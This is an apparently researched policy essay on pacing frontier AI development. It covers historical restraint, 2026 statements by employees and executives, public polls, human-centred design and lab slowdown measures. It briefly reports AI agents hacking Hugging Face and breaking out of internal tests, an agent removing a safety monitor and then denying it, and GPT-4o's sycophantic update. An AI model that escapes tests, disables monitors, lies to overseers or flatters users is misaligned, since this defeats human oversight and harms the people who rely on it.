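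Social disapproval was powerful in all three cases, especially when regulation backed it. Scientists had unusual influence while a technology was young. For example, the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than 20-fold within two years after the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on discussing it. Limits on use also slowed later progress, since building fewer reactors gave engineers less chance to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

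AI Impacts acknowledges the main weakness of these examples. Society would have gained a great deal, but it is unclear how much of that gain any one company or government could have kept. Pfizer, for instance, might have earned little extra by selling the same vaccines two months earlier. The temptation to go ahead was therefore smaller than the total benefit suggests. Frontier labs face a larger temptation because they expect to collect much of the value they create.

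These cases also show that people can slow a technology down for poor reasons, so succeeding doesn't prove that they should have. The group considers current nuclear safety rules badly mistaken, and burning coal instead of using nuclear power kills thousands of people a year.

### How closely AI resembles these cases

| Technology | Main source of money | Early revenue | What a rival needs to copy it | How easily others detect a breach | Military value |
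|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts | Governments | None | Shipyards and years of work | Easily | High |
| Atomic bomb | Governments | None | Secrets, uranium and huge factories | With difficulty in wartime | Very high |
| Long-range missiles | Governments | None | A rocket industry | Easily once satellites existed | Very high |
| Genetic engineering in 1975 | Public grants | None | An ordinary biology laboratory | With difficulty | Some |
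| Cloning and heritable editing | Mostly public grants | Almost none | Skilled staff and a fertility clinic | With difficulty before a birth | Little |
| Medicines | Companies | Only after approval | Chemistry or biology, though patents forbid it | Easily once on sale | Little |
| Frontier AI | Companies | Large | Chips and engineers, with help from copied outputs or stolen weights | Data centres easily, their use with difficulty | High |

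No earlier technology combines all of AI's features. Medicines show that private investment does not rule out restraint. The timing of revenue is a bigger obstacle. Drug companies have always known that approval comes before sales, whereas AI labs already have customers who would notice a delay. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, observes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that developers more readily gave up a technology when it took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the way. AI has yielded profitable products at nearly every stage of its development.

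Limits on a technology are harder to enforce when it is easy to copy, because more people can break them. But followers who copy the leader also slow down when the leader does. The Soviet bomb, which drew on stolen American work, fits that pattern.

Governments limited battleships and missiles only after years of racing, once each could count the other's weapons. AI is harder to monitor because, as AI Impacts notes, a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same as one updating a search engine. Current verification proposals try to overcome this difficulty. Military value makes the problem worse, because a government then has more to lose by trusting a rival it cannot check. The restraint of biologists and drug companies is therefore better evidence of what labs could do under a domestic rule than of what the United States and China would do without inspections.

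### What a handful of chosen cases can support

People who collect historical cases usually have a conclusion in mind. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is designed to find cases in which somebody held back, so it can't be used to estimate how often people do. The Bulletin's article likewise picks two races that were based on mistakes, although it acknowledges that not all races are. A defender of racing could instead cite the Soviet bomb, which arrived sooner than expected.

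The historical record understates restraint because, as Maas points out, the weapons that countries built are well known, while the ones they abandoned survive in obscure files. He has gathered about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, but says that many need much more study. Some may not be restraint at all. For example, he attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation.

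Six cases would be too few to estimate reliably how common restraint is, even if they were an unbiased sample. If three of six randomly chosen technologies showed restraint, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 12% to 88%. The cases also influenced one another. For example, American officials who remembered being surprised by the Soviet bomb had more reason to believe in a missile gap.

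A few cases can still refute a universal claim. Asilomar counts against the claim that competitors never hold back from a valuable technology, and the drug industry against the claim that a common rule would end competition. But we can't use these cases to estimate how likely AI labs or governments are to hold back. The battleship race is as relevant to that estimate as the pause in genetic engineering, and in 1912 Britain and Germany failed to agree even though they could see each other's ships.

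## What employees, executives, experts and the public say they want

In 2026, many people who build AI and most Americans polled about it said they wanted a slower pace of development, or at least the means to impose one. Their goals were broadly similar, unlike those of Britain and Germany, which failed to agree in 1912 largely because they wanted incompatible things. How much this similarity proves depends on what people endorsed and what they would give up to get it.

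### What employees asked for in July

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that 1,386 people eventually signed. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the American government to support international work on technical and governance methods to "deliberately pace the frontier".

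The signatories did not ask any lab to slow down immediately, and proposed no speed limit or date. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary". Someone who considered the current pace acceptable could therefore have signed.

Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate to slow down a "deadly race", because nobody was willing to stop alone. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the lab Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows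 that everyone else knows it, and so on. In an assurance game, each side holds back only if it expects the other to, and a public list of names can help create that expectation.

The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Google DeepMind, so support extended to senior leadership. According to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within a day.

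The number of signatures does not show what share of employees agree, because people chose whether to sign and nobody counted those who read the statement and declined. Signing may also have seemed risky at first. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has a copy of the list saved on the first day, in which 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous.

### What the executives endorsed in September

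Altman's position changed over the summer. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, as Axios reported. By September 12, he was saying this without the "may".

That morning, at 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents.
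2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step alone and called on governments to require other labs to do the same. The second and third steps depend on other people. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

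Berkowitz records how the other executives replied over the next nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, quoted the essay at about 11 a.m. and wrote "Dario is right". Musk had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but he had not joined the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed working through.

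Musk endorsed the essay in general terms, Altman endorsed its aim, and Hassabis endorsed its direction. None of them promised in his reply to admit evaluators or accept a particular limit, and the labs' interests are most likely to diverge over such details. For example, a rule that halved every lab's rate of progress would keep the leader in front, while a fixed cap on capability would let the followers catch up. Two executives can therefore both sincerely want to limit the pace of frontier development while each favours a rule that slows the other more.

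### Employees' fears in November

Some employees had become more alarmed by the autumn. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, a much stronger demand than the one in the July statement.

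Employees with direct knowledge of the models also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to delays it had already accepted.

The report is good evidence that these disagreements exist, but not of how common each view is. Its sources were anonymous, it gives no figure for "many", and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones.

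Another proposal was for companies to use future frontier models only internally. They could still race out of sight, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

### What experts think of the race

Researchers have asked outside experts about the dangers of AI more often than about the speed of development they would prefer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 international specialists in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, participants rated 24 risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their ratings. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and deploy AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

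Experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest rating with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they put the chance that racing would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 at 16.6% if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A very expensive cyberattack could qualify, so the figure is not comparable with estimates of the chance of human extinction.

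The experts expected "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures to lower that chance to 7%. Saeri and colleagues caution that larger risks may have fallen further simply because they started higher. That does not fully explain the result for racing. The estimate for racing fell by more than half, while the estimate for dangerous capabilities started higher, at 21.5%, and fell by a little over two fifths, to 12%. The experts therefore seem to have considered racing unusually easy to reduce. But the study did not define the measures, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a reporting rule.

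Only experts in a given risk rated its severity. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often.

AI researchers were divided about pace in late 2023. An AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers included a question about which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. Those answers came before AI agents could do much research or break out of their tests, so they are a poor guide to opinion in 2026, but they are still a reason not to treat the signatories of the July statement as typical of the field.

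### How the public answers, and how the question matters

The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, interviewed 2,140 American adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Pollsters have worded the choice in several other ways. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked about pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a Gallup survey, described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, asked about safety rules that might slow development. A Fox News poll, reported by Balara (2025), set caution against staying ahead of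 countries like China. America's New Majority Project, a polling group linked to Republican politician Newt Gingrich, asked the same people about the speed of AI development before and after they considered China becoming the world leader in AI.

| Choice offered | Sample and date | For caution | For speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | 64% | 8% | Labow |
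| For or against a temporary pause | 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | 67% | 16% | Verasight |
| For or against independent safety standards, even if they slow AI | Adults, September 2026 | 86% | 9% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Keep safety rules, or develop AI as quickly as possible | Adults, 2025 | 80% | 9% | Vigers and Lall |
| Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | Registered voters, December 2025 | About 80% | About 20% | Balara |
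| Policies for the fastest development, after considering China | Americans, by 2024 | Not given | 33% | America's New Majority Project |

Support for speed is higher when the question mentions China, but it remains a minority view. Comparing different polls exaggerates or hides some of the effect, because their answer options differ too. Fox News, for example, offered only two answers, so people who thought the pace was about right had to pick a side. In a more direct comparison by America's New Majority Project, support for the fastest development rose from an apparent 19% to 33%. But those respondents had just been prompted to think about a threat, and the effect might fade.

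In April 2026, Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result, according to Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In the company's survey a year earlier, a majority also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's progress.

Mentioning China may also change who favours speed. In an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026, 79% of people aged 65 and older said AI was advancing too quickly, the highest share of any age group, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*. Yet in the Fox News poll, voters of that age were more likely than those under 30 to support forging ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 56% of those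 65 and older considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 26% of those under 30.

Americans are cautious about AI even though few think their country is ahead. Pew Research Center found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, although Epoch AI's measurements put Chinese models about seven months behind.

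Gallup and Quinnipiac acknowledged in their poll questions that safety rules may slow AI down, but did not mention what people might lose as a result, such as earlier cures for diseases. Support for the rules could fall if they did.

Poll results also depend on whether pollsters offer a middle option. In an October 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options in September 2026. It found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people who support a pause when it is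 the only option offered would probably prefer a slowdown.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. An organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician who campaigns for AI safety, commissioned the poll and had no obvious reason to play the issue down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that when AP-NORC asked only about priorities for AI policy, about 8 in 10 adults called human control extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

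### Shared aims without assurance

Many of the executives and employees who have spoken publicly would rather have every lab slow down than every lab race. This weakens the idea that labs race because their aims conflict. The preference is consistent with both an assurance game, in which a lab would hold back if its rivals did, and a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would use the chance to get ahead. Neither the July statement nor the executives' replies in September settled which of these the labs are in. Labs in an assurance game mainly need assurance about one another, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to penalise cheating.

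Executives have an incentive to overstate their willingness to slow down. They give up almost nothing by endorsing a slower pace before a rule requires it, and the endorsement can improve their company's reputation. According to Berkowitz, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Both companies did later delay some of their work, which makes their statements more credible than they were on September 12.

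Voters can push a government towards a common rule, but they do not choose a lab's training schedule. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. All of these polls were American, so they cannot show whether people in China want a slower pace, or whether their government would listen if they did. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change in attitude there.

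In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans surveyed did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI. Someone can favour joint restraint and still want to race because they don't trust China to comply, and only evidence about what China is doing could change their mind.

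## What human-centred development would require

A lab can act on the public's wish for human control of AI without waiting for its rivals or for China, because it decides what it builds, whom it builds for, and which tests its products must pass. Human-centred design offers methods for making those decisions. Its main schools agree that a technology should serve the people who live with it, but disagree about what that involves.

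### Four schools

The International Organization for Standardization has had a standard on human-centred design since 1999. Under the 2019 version, ISO 9241-210, designers study who will use a system and in what circumstances, specify what those people need, produce a design and test it against those needs. They repeat these steps until the design meets them. Users take part throughout, and the designers keep monitoring the product after release because some effects appear only after long use. They judge success mainly by usability, which a model's score on a general benchmark cannot show, because usability depends on how effectively, efficiently and comfortably particular people can reach their goals in a particular setting.

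Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, is more concerned with control. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he treats human control and automation as two separate dimensions, whereas engineers had long placed them at opposite ends of a single scale. He argues that a good design can often score high on both. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment and can override the settings. A coding agent built on this principle might show its plan before acting, keep a log and let the user undo each step. Shneiderman accepts that some devices, such as airbags, have to act too fast for anyone to intervene.

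Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington have developed value-sensitive design since the 1990s. They begin with values such as privacy and autonomy, and consider indirect stakeholders, the people affected by a system they never use. In one study, they gave office workers a live view of a public plaza on a large screen. They also questioned people crossing the plaza, and some objected to appearing on the screen, a problem that a usability test with only the office workers would have missed.

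In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that companies too often use technology to replace or monitor workers when they could use it to extend what workers can do. Self-checkout machines replace cashiers but add little productivity, since customers do the scanning instead. A tool that helped an inexperienced electrician diagnose an unfamiliar fault would make that electrician more valuable to employers. Acemoglu and Johnson partly blame American tax law, which taxes wages much more heavily than equipment and software, so they want governments as well as companies to change.

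The schools can judge the same product differently. If a bank replaced its telephone staff with a chatbot that solved most customers' problems in two minutes, the chatbot might easily pass a usability test. Shneiderman would ask whether customers could correct its mistakes or reach a person, and Friedman would ask whether it exposed information about a customer's relatives. Acemoglu and Johnson would probably prefer a system that helped the telephone staff handle harder problems, even if customers were equally happy with the chatbot.

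All four concern the direction of development more than its speed. Their main conflict with the claim that racing is necessary arises where involving people and testing with them takes time that a rival would not spend. Acemoglu has also argued for slower adoption of AI, but in separate work with Todd Lensman, and because some of the damage might be irreversible.

### Five decisions that would change

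| Decision | Under growth-first norms | Under human-centred rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets a product's goals? | Executives with targets for users and revenue | A team that has studied the people affected, together with some of them |
| What can block a release? | Severe safety failures | Also damage to people's judgement, wellbeing or work |
| How do affected people take part? | They use and rate the finished product | They help to set requirements and test early versions |
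| Which tasks stay under human decision? | Those the model still does badly | Those where mistakes are hard to reverse or somebody must answer for the result |
| What does the lab monitor after release? | Daily use and subscriptions | Also long-term effects on users and on other people |

Growth-first measures have some use, but each predictably misses something. Engagement is higher when someone chats for hours out of loneliness than when someone solves a problem in two minutes and leaves. Revenue reflects the wishes of whoever pays, which at work is usually the employer rather than the person using the tool. A model's benchmark score rises when it finishes a task, whether or not a user could have understood or stopped what it did.

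The power to block a release is probably the most important change, because without it the others might not matter when a launch date is near. The lab would have to choose the measure and the passing score before seeing the results, and give the decision to someone whose pay does not depend on the launch. Otherwise managers could always find a reason to dismiss a disappointing result.

People can stay in charge of an AI agent without approving everything it does. A user who has to confirm 500 steps of an agent's work will soon click without reading. A better design would let the agent do reversible work alone, but require the user's approval before it deleted records, spent money or wrote to other people.

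Participation takes more work than the surveys and ratings that labs already collect. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it: listening to teenagers about healthy use of AI, and an alliance with 18 universities whose members look for faults in AI systems. The teenagers can explain what they need, and the universities can find failures that Microsoft's own staff might miss, but neither group necessarily has any power over a release.

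### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is a useful test of these rules because the company published a detailed account of its decisions, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

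OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

- Automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour generally gave good results.
- Expert testers tried it by hand. Some said that its behaviour felt "slightly off", though their concerns were more about tone and style than about sycophancy.
- Safety tests could block a release, but they looked mostly for harm that a malicious user might do.
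- In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The company gave its users' approval more weight than its testers' unease and completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see a problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

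Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the hands-on checks. Interconnects is more sympathetic, noting that OpenAI had roughly hundreds of signals to consider and that relying on a few people's impressions feels risky. Both may be right, but more signals of the same kind would not have helped much, because a test of whether people like an answer is likely to favour flattery. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

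Under human-centred rules, OpenAI would have delayed the release until somebody could explain the testers' complaint. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so they had an obvious explanation to check. They could have shown the model several flawed business plans, presenting each one once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and counted how often its verdict changed. A trial with volunteers could then have shown whether people made worse decisions after using the model for several weeks.

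If the first test had taken two weeks, users would have kept the earlier version, which OpenAI had to restore anyway. The company expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so probably few customers were waiting for it. Any useful improvements in memory or recent data would have arrived two weeks later, but the actual release did not deliver them any sooner, because OpenAI withdrew the whole update.

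The rule would also delay some harmless updates, since testers will sometimes dislike a change that does no harm. These false alarms would be a small burden for a lab with enough testers and a moderate one for a lab without. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a little under a year, or about one every ten weeks. If a false alarm had delayed every update by two weeks while other staff worked on the next one, users would have received each improvement two weeks late, but OpenAI would have released updates at the same rate. If the same staff had had to do the extra testing, the interval would have grown to 12 weeks, and OpenAI would have released about a sixth fewer updates a year.

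OpenAI could not be sure that a two-week investigation would have found the fault, but a mistaken release could affect far more people than a delay in a small trial. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and many had come to rely on it for personal advice.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers. These rules are human-centred, although OpenAI did not call them that. Half a year later, it declared a "Code Orange" because a safer chatbot was not connecting with users, which showed how hard the rules might be to keep.

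### What Microsoft and OpenAI have written down

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

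The overriding aim of human-centred development is for people to keep meaningful control over AI. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it could succeed only by working around the rules. This would depart from ranking models by benchmark score, since a model that stops at a restriction may score lower than one that finds a way past it.

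*Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet using the principles to train models. It planned to revise them after a public consultation and apply them from 2027. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) notes that the code covers only the models Microsoft develops itself, not those it sells from other companies. Consulting the public on a finished draft is a weaker form of participation than the ISO standard describes, because Microsoft had already chosen the questions.

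OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29. Human agency and care are now two of its five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care means paying attention to the circumstances of everyone affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. Agency is close to Shneiderman's idea of control, and care covers Friedman's indirect stakeholders. Neither definition mentions jobs or wages, which are Acemoglu and Johnson's main concern.

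The new Spec also deals with a difficulty that the GPT-4o update exposed. A model optimised for immediate approval may flatter its users, but a model that privately decides what they "really" want takes the decision away from them. In OpenAI's example of an angry email, the model can point out that the user may later regret sending it, but should leave the choice to them.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new spec similar to the old one in practice. He objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects to a lower level, where a user can explicitly override it. That change matters for human-centred development because side effects often fall on people other than the user. Its practical effect may be small, since OpenAI's separate rules against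 harm remain.

Both companies have mainly described how a model should behave, whereas the ISO standard describes how an organisation should make decisions. This difference mattered in April 2025, when OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy but its release process did not test for it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. OpenAI would make the Spec much stronger by publishing a test for each value and the minimum score a model needs for release.

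### Whether these methods work, and how much time they take

Studies of AI in use give some good evidence that testing with people finds faults that laboratory tests miss. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes a Google system that looked for eye disease in photographs. The system had matched specialists in laboratory tests. In Thai clinics, nurses often had to take the photographs in poor light, and the system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images because their quality was too low to judge. Some patients then had to travel to a specialist even when the nurse saw nothing wrong. Visiting the clinics earlier would have delayed the launch, but the team had to solve these problems eventually.

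Design can also change how a model affects its users. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students one of two GPT-4 tutors, or neither, while they practised mathematics. One tutor behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. The other used hints that teachers had helped to write and avoided giving away answers. Compared with students who had no tutor, those with the ordinary tutor solved 48% more practice problems, and those with the teachers' version solved 127% more. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary tutor scored 17% lower than those who had never had one, while students who had used the teachers' version scored about the same as those without a tutor. The more careful design removed the harm but did not improve learning. Students with the ordinary tutor did not realise that they had learned less,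 so a satisfaction survey would not have found the fault.

Some evidence also supports AI that extends workers' abilities. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-service workers who could choose whether to use replies suggested by an AI system. With the system, workers solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained about twice as much. But a study of one company's staff cannot show whether such tools raise wages or employment across the economy.

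Human control does not always improve results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI alone was better than people alone, people working with it tended to do worse than the AI, perhaps because they overruled it at the wrong moments. Those experiments used older systems, and AI now outperforms people at many more tasks. A lab that has people make a decision may therefore have to justify this on grounds of accountability, consent or the danger of a rare disaster, and accept somewhat lower average accuracy.

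There is less evidence about speed. Reviews of ordinary software projects mostly find that projects involving users tend to produce more successful systems, but this may be because well-run projects are more likely to involve users. These reviews are also weak evidence about a frontier lab that expects a rival to launch next week. The GPT-4o case suggests a delay of weeks for a change in behaviour. Measuring effects on learning, loneliness or employment takes months or years, so a lab could not finish such studies before every release. It would have to release to a limited group first, or keep measuring after release and be willing to withdraw the product.

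### Objections

Critics can fairly call the term vague, because a company can describe nearly any product as human-centred. Even people who use the term carefully may disagree about whether it applies, as the bank's chatbot shows. A company can make it more precise by saying which people it means, what it will measure and what result would stop a release, since the label adds little if no result would.

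A company can also use the language of human-centred design to make racing look better. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that AI should maximise human empowerment. They call this "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence. They also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and argue that commercial competition drives progress and gives people choice. These views are compatible, but a value that supports both building and limiting AI doesn't determine how fast a lab should go, and an executive can cite it for whichever decision the company prefers. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model went beyond what users had asked, is much better evidence than these statements that the company takes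 human control seriously.

Users who prefer a faster or more flattering product pose a harder problem. Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), had people discuss personal conflicts with AI models. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. Many users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and within days the company restored paying customers' access to the old model.

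A lab that puts people's longer-term interests first may therefore lose some users to one that doesn't. The necessity claim is partly right here, and the loss could be serious for a company that depends on consumers. It should be smaller where the buyer can see the harm. A school that learns about the Turkish experiment has reason to pay for the tutor that withholds answers, and a hospital may be liable for a tool that its nurses cannot correct. For consumer chatbots, a rule requiring every company to test for sycophancy would protect the careful ones, much as drug regulation does.

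Human-centred design does least to reduce the danger of losing control of AI. Microsoft calls containing, controlling and aligning superintelligence "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced" (quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft*, 2026). Usability tests and trials with volunteers take place when a product is nearly ready, but OpenAI's agents broke out during internal tests. A rule that a model must accept oversight helps only if the model follows it. Constantin notes that a week before OpenAI published its new Spec, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

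Labs could reduce this danger if they applied the same principles to their own research. Under Shneiderman's approach, researchers would understand and approve each important change to a new model. Under Acemoglu and Johnson's, labs would favour tools that make researchers better at their work over agents that replace them. Either approach would limit recursive self-improvement, because AI could improve AI only as fast as people could follow. A lab that did this would develop AI more slowly as well as in a different direction, and would lose much more ground to its rivals than it would from two weeks of testing.

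## Ways for a lab to slow down, and how much each would slow it

A lab makes its models more capable by searching for better methods and then training a new model with them. The search takes labour, from people and increasingly from AI agents, and computing power for testing ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of this research is proportional to

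labour⁰·⁵⁵ × computing power⁰·⁴⁵.

A lab can slow down by using weaker AI labour, giving research less computing power, or training its new models later. It can also make each new model pass a safety test before work continues, or stop research altogether. The resulting delay ranges from a few days to years.

### What Anthropic announced in November

For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use that model to make later models more capable. Amodei announced this waiting period on November 30, 2026. Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may postpone it again if he is not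 satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier to work such as alignment.

Amodei described the 14-day wait as an experiment. He suggested that American law set a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the five elements Amodei wants in such a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

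### How much time the steps would gain

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of both steps, using a model of how AI speeds up its own research. The model comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Lifland's colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026), roughly estimates the effect of a 15% cap on the share of a lab's computing power that goes to making AI more capable, which Anthropic has not adopted.

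| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
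| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | Explosive self-improvement | About 1 year |

A waiting period keeps a lab's AI research agents behind its best model. A fixed wait has more effect as progress speeds up. If AI made research ten times as fast, a 14-day wait would leave the agents 140 days' worth of ordinary progress behind the newest model.

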